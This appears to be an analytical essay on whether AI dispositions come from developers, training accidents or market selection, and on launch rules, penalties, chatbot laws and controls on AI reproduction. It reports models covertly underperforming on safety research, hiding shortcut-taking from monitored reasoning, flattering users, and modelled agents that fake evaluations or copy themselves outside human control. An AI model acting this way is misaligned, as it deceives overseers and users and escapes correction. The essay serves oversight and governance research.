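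These arguments weaken the idea that a developer can guarantee good outcomes by training one model well, but they don't show that the ecosystem sets the model's dispositions. The booking agents could keep the same tendencies while their surroundings changed what those tendencies led to. To affect dispositions, the surroundings must change how the agents learn or which agents people keep.

An AI's surroundings can also change the standard people use to judge its dispositions. Großmann calls this performative target shift and suggests that long contact with AI agents might make people more willing to let them act independently. People who once thought a model overstepped by booking holidays without asking could then come to see this as normal, even though the model's behaviour had not changed. A developer that measures alignment only by current approval would record an improvement. The developer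 would have to score old and new versions of the model against both the earlier and current standards to detect the shift.

### Unintended traits from training alone

An unwanted disposition that training produced may look like a product of the market. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

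The gap grew during reinforcement learning. That stage can include rewards based on users' ratings, so the timing alone doesn't rule out user influence. But customers have no obvious reason to reward a model for secretly doing poor work on safety research, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Training meant to make the model careful about ethics may also have affected tasks where OpenAI wanted either honest effort or an open refusal, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which supports Müller and colleagues' point about the limits of judging a system from outside.

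Training can also generalise in the direction a developer wants. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. After Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

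Developers can change a model's dispositions a great deal without any market, but the model may not learn what they intend to teach. Someone choosing among Anthropic's models by that one test could have picked the model trained on similar cases, even though it had improved mainly at the test. Selection would then have favoured a disposition that looked broader than it was.

### How to tell the causes apart

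Three explanations compete when an AI agent has a surprising trait. Each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer choice | Specifications or rewards that called for the trait before it appeared | Records of staff trying to prevent it |
| Training accident | The trait appears in copies trained without user feedback, although nobody asked for it | It appears only when training includes users' reactions |
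| Ecosystem selection | Versions with the trait gain more users or descendants, and random choice among the same versions doesn't increase it | Versions with and without it spread equally |

User feedback can act through both learning and selection, so an experiment has to separate them. Suppose a model gives in to users' mistaken claims in 20% of tests before it receives any feedback. Researchers train ten copies on real user ratings and ten more on the same ratings shuffled among the answers. The shuffled ratings serve the same purpose as the neutral condition in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. After training, the copies given real ratings give in to mistaken claims in 35% of tests on average, and the copies given shuffled ratings in 24%. The extra training accounts for 4 points of the increase, and users' preferences account for another 11.

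Next, an A/B test picks one of the ten copies trained on real ratings, and that copy gives in 41% of the time. A copy chosen at random would give in 35% of the time on average, so selection added 6 points. A single winner's result could be due to chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure several times. The original 20% rate came before user feedback and needs a separate explanation. The developer may have asked for an agreeable model, or the trait may have come from pretraining or an earlier stage of post-training.

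Published experiments have used parts of this design. Meta's test of heart reactions included a version trained without them, which isolates the effect of adding that reward. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol shows that the gap was new, but the two models may differ in many ways. A better test would be to train copies of Astra, each with a different part of its reinforcement learning removed.

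Placing the same model in different markets holds the developer's contribution constant. When Pilgrim and colleagues did this with Claude, the payment rules accounted for the difference between the accurate and careless populations. But the collapse in accuracy required both the charge for tokens and Claude's reliance on written steps. A model that could multiply large numbers without writing out the steps might have stayed accurate in both markets. Dividing the result into a developer's share and a market's share would therefore be misleading.

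A similar difficulty arises when developers anticipate the market. A company may train a warm assistant because it expects warmth to sell, before any user has tried it. Its staff made the choice, but they would have chosen differently if they had expected customers to want something else. Researchers could ask how much revenue the company would lose by training a candid assistant instead. A developer that would lose 1% has considerable freedom, but if candour would put it out of business, Hendrycks's description of competition fits better. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update suggests that a leading company had some freedom in April 2025, although it went back to an earlier version that also flattered users.

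All these comparisons require records. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of each agent's system prompts, memory states, tools, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. With those records, an investigator could find the first version that had a trait and check what had changed just before. The investigator would still need usage figures to tell whether the trait helped that version spread.

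### Cause, correction and responsibility

Knowing what caused a disposition is not enough to determine who can correct it or who should be held responsible for it. For example, a million users may each contribute one click to a reward that teaches a model to flatter. No single user can see the combined effect or remove the reward, but the developer can do both.

| Case | Cause | Who could correct it | Who is responsible |
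|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery learned from user ratings | Users' preferences and the decision to train on them | The developer | Mainly the developer, which can measure the combined effect |
| Careless answers where buyers pay for tokens | The price of tokens, unchecked errors and the model's need to write out its steps | Buyers, by checking answers, and operators, by changing prompts | Buyers and operators, to the extent that they could have known about the errors |
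| Refusals removed from an open-weight copy | The programmer who changed it | The programmer, or a site that hosts the copy | Mainly the programmer, and the original developer if it could foresee serious harm |
| Hidden poor work by GPT-6 Astra | Probably training, by an unknown route | OpenAI | OpenAI, particularly once its staff had noticed |

The shares in the last column are moral judgements, and people could reasonably assign them differently. Großmann offers a useful principle from negligence law, which judges people's actions by what they could have known at the time. A bad outcome does not by itself prove that a model was misaligned or that its developer was careless. Großmann also argues that people who deploy agents, enable their actions or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable for the effects.

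By this standard, a developer's responsibility for a behavior can grow even if the cause of that behavior stays the same. Before April 2025, a company might have said it didn't expect thumbs-up data to make a model flatter its users. After OpenAI published its account, a company that trained on the same kind of data without testing for flattery would have a much weaker excuse.

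## Changing what the ecosystem rewards

Testing for flattery makes a difference only if a bad result can stop a release. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of OpenAI's staff thought the model felt wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good A/B results. A developer can change its own rules for release, and other people can change what a flattering or careless agent earns, what it costs, and whether anyone may copy it.

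| Lever | What it changes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rules | Which versions reach users | Developers |
| Later measures of benefit | What training rewards and which version wins a test | Developers, and operators with their own records |
| Penalties | How far an agent spreads after failing an evaluation | Developers, platforms and regulators |
| Laws and lawsuits | The cost of selling certain behaviour | Legislators, attorneys general and injured users |
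| Limits on copying | Which agents can leave descendants | Governments, cloud companies and sites that host models |

### Launch rules at OpenAI

Until the update, the safety checks that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company tested for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025 it promised to consider blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

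Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI still applies the rules itself, and it did not specify how much flattery would be too much.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, pushed back against delusional thinking, and that an October update was meant to recognise distress better. They also report that Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents. These changes show that the company could make its models safer, but they don't show that the new rules ever blocked a launch.

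They may also have made ChatGPT less popular. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Users can now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

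The reporters give no figure for lost use, so the evidence for it is Turley's judgement, as his employees recounted it. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than safety, and many users resented losing the old model without warning. OpenAI could measure the effect on use by A/B testing two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they validate users.

Letting users choose a personality may win some of them back, but it also returns part of the decision to the users whose approval caused the flattery. An assistant can be friendly without flattering people. OpenAI would have to test each personality separately, because an average across all of them could hide one that flatters.

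### Can one company bear the cost?

Suppose a company makes its assistant more candid, and each month 2% of its users leave for a more flattering rival. After three months it has lost about 6%, more than the growth OpenAI's memo called for. After a year it has lost 22%. If every company made the same change at once, those users would have no flattering rival to join, and each company would lose only the people who stopped using assistants altogether.

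Companies have noticed this difference. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that when the states sued in October 2026, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". In August, Meta had agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement. The measures did not bind its competitors, and Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. A company can sincerely argue for industry-wide rules and still use that argument to put off acting alone.

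How large a loss a company can bear also depends on its market position. According to the states' complaints, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so OpenAI could survive a loss that would ruin a small rival. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may lose little by being candid, provided its customers check the work. The example's 2% is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero if most users don't mind candour.

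### Measuring benefit later

OpenAI's list of promises did not include a measure of whether users were better off weeks after a conversation. Such a measure could change which version wins. Suppose a flattering version scores 0.9 on approval straight after a chat and 0.5 when the company asks the same users four weeks later how the advice turned out. A candid version scores 0.7 and 0.8. If w is the weight on immediate approval, the candid version wins when

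0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) > 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w)

which is true for any w below 0.6. The company could keep using thumbs-up data, as long as it didn't let them dominate.

A later survey has its own biases. People who left the service after taking bad advice won't respond, and people who still believe a false answer will rate it highly. Records of what happened are more reliable, such as whether a customer got the refund or, as Cursor already measures, whether a programmer kept the code, but personal advice seldom leaves such a record.

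The amount people use a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it helps them. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company that rewarded time spent would count some of the users who were doing worst as successes.

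### Why a harsher penalty can backfire

A developer or regulator can also restrict agents that fail an evaluation. Lo and Zhao examine this by comparing four kinds of agent:

- An unhelpful agent spends everything on its own growth.
- A helpful agent gives up a share c of its resources to help people.
- A pretender doesn't help but spends a share c_D on passing the evaluation.
- An escaper spends a share c_E on copying itself through channels that people don't control.

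The evaluator misjudges helpful and unhelpful agents with probability ε. An agent that fails loses a share π of its copies. Relative to an unhelpful agent that nobody penalises, the four grow by these factors:

- Unhelpful: 1 − (1 − ε)π
- Helpful: (1 − c)(1 − επ)
- Pretender: 1 − c_D
- Escaper: 1 − c_E

In Lo and Zhao's example, helping costs 10%, pretending 15% and escaping 20%, and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time.

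| Penalty (π) | Unhelpful | Helpful | Pretender | Escaper | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Unhelpful |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretender |

A weak penalty costs an unhelpful agent less than it would spend on helping. A severe one hurts helpful agents too, because the evaluator sometimes fails them by mistake, while pretenders always pass. Helping wins only if the penalty is above

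c/(1 − 2ε + cε)

and below

(the smaller of c_D and c_E, minus c)/(ε(1 − c))

or between about 12% and 56% in this example.

Under the same formulas, the penalties that favour helping depend heavily on how often the evaluator is wrong. At a 5% error rate, any penalty above 11% favours helping. At 20%, the penalty must be between 16% and 28%, and at 30% no penalty works. Even at the original 10% error rate, no penalty works if pretending costs less than about 11%, which is only slightly more than helping costs.

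Lo and Zhao assume that pretenders never fail the evaluation. If evaluators failed pretenders at least as often as they wrongly failed helpful agents, no penalty in this example would be too severe. A regulator with a limited budget may therefore achieve more by looking for pretenders than by raising fines.

Google saw something similar within a single model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then wrote less about shortcuts but kept taking them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took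 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. The model also learned, whereas Lo and Zhao's agents never change and only their numbers do. But anyone who judged the run by what the model openly discussed would have recorded a large improvement. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

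### When restrictions end

Even if a penalty produces real help, the help may stop when the penalty ends. Lo and Zhao show that restrictions change which lineages are common at the time, but not which ones selection will favour afterwards.

Suppose 99% of agents help on the day the restrictions end, but people don't reward helping, and helpful agents are copied 5% less than the rest in each cycle. After 50 cycles 88% of agents still help, after 100 cycles 37% do, and after 150 cycles 4% do. An audit soon after the restrictions ended would find almost nothing wrong. If each cycle took a month, helpful agents would lose their majority after about seven and a half years. If each cycle took five hours, as with Cursor's updates to Composer, they would lose it within three weeks.

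The decline stops if no unhelpful lineage survives, but only until someone creates a new one. People can also prevent it by rewarding helpful agents accurately enough to make up for what they lose by helping (rB ≥ c). Lo and Zhao stress that such rewards should be in place before restrictions end, because a helpful lineage that has become rare may take a long time to recover.

Lo and Zhao have in mind a future in which AI systems can copy themselves without people's permission. A milder version of the same problem could arise when any temporary rule ends. If a court ordered a company to stop flattering users for five years, and its customers still preferred flattery when the order expired, the company would have the same reason as before to flatter them.

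### Companion chatbot laws

A law can impose the same cost on every company in a market. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten add protections for minors, which generally require reasonable measures against emotional dependency and manipulative ways of keeping them engaged, such as points for continuing to chat.

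California and New York have since gone further. California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York's new law regulates dispositions directly. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of prohibited feature, including "flattery or sycophancy", appeals to the user's emotions, and optimising engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safeguards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The bill's stated starting date is 1 January 2027.

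New York's ban also covers any user whose age the company hasn't checked. A company can comply by removing flattery for everyone, or by checking ages and continuing to flatter adults. If flattery increases sales, the second option is more attractive, and competition for adult users would still favor assistants that flatter.

The bill's wording may also be a problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill for similar reasons. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) argued that it would discourage useful AI for young people and should cover only children under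 13.

The objection has merit, even though the association's members have money at stake. A careless evaluator could think a tutor is flattering a pupil when it praises a correct answer. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a vague rule raises the error rate, which narrows the range of penalties that work. New York's attorney general could reduce the problem with a more precise test. For example, an evaluator could ask a chatbot to grade the same essay twice, presenting it once as the pupil's own work and once as a stranger's. Giving a higher grade when the essay is presented as the pupil's own would be evidence of flattery, but praising it both times would not.

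Rules also differ between states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills that states introduced in 2026. A company may follow the strictest rule everywhere because that is cheapest, or it may build a separate version for each group of states.

The EU's AI Act more generally bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children. But a single compliment rarely causes significant harm, and a company could argue that flattery its model learned in training was not a purposeful technique.

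### Lawsuits over harmful validation

Lawsuits can address behaviour that no chatbot law covers, though usually only after someone has suffered harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Florida had sued in June. The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

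These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it neglects young users. It says that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. A few teenagers could still be using it heavily. If 98 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other two used it for four hours, the average would be under 15 minutes.

On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described families who had taken OpenAI to court in San Francisco. They say ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. It is still uncertain whether courts will hold OpenAI responsible, but a ruling for the families would give every developer a reason to reduce harmful validation before being sued.

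The states' main charge, by contrast, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. A company could respond to that charge by making the product safer or by making weaker claims about it, and changing its advertising is cheaper than building a new model. Any settlement would therefore need to specify how the model must behave and let someone outside the company test it.

### Assessing whether an agent can evolve

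Laws on flattery address what an agent does to its users. Rana and Singh want regulators to also ask whether a system can become a lineage. They argue that current AI governance, which focuses on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight, could miss the point at which a product becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. One system they cite, Continual Harness, lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run.

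Their "evolvability risk assessment" would check the five properties described earlier, such as self-copying and inherited memory, and tie release to fixed conditions:

- The agent cannot obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without human supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature, and its developer can revoke it.
- The agent runs in an isolated environment, and someone independent logs its high-risk actions.
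- The agent passes shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions that differ from its training.

Signatures would have helped in the case of MJ Rathbun if every change to the agent's personality file had required a new signature identifying who made the change. They would help less with open-weight models, since someone who runs a model on a private computer can remove the software that checks signatures.

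Rana and Singh's proposal is a short letter without data. They ask for measurable thresholds but don't specify how evolvable an agent must be before their conditions apply. Nearly every commercial assistant faces selection by users and buyers, and many keep memories, so a regulator would still face the hardest decision, which is what combination of properties should trigger the full set of controls. Self-copying without approval is the clearest candidate because it removes the owner's control over reproduction.

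### Central control of AI reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and call for central human control of AI reproduction. They argue that in an ecosystem, unlike under a breeder, nobody has the authority to stop a harmful lineage from spreading. If many people copy and modify agents independently, each may act sensibly and still help such a lineage spread.

Such control would be hard to enforce. Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million models, and people have already downloaded many of them. Müller and his co-authors would treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) as genetic material, so the controls would have to cover those too. Governments could more easily supervise large cloud companies and hosting sites, which know their customers and can close accounts. But small models run on ordinary computers, and people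 can copy them from one computer to another without going through a company.

Central control would also give someone the power to decide which dispositions survive. The Pentagon removed Claude from its systems after a dispute over terms of use, but contractors and users elsewhere could still choose it. If a single authority licensed all copying, a similar dispute could remove a model from the whole market. Even an honest authority could mistakenly approve a model whose flattery its tests had missed, and users would then have fewer alternatives.

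A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Governments could require a named person to approve each copy that an agent makes of itself and to answer for what the copy does, while leaving people free to copy and modify models themselves. This would address the ecosystem scenario that most worries Müller and his co-authors, but not flattery, which spreads through copies that people make on purpose.
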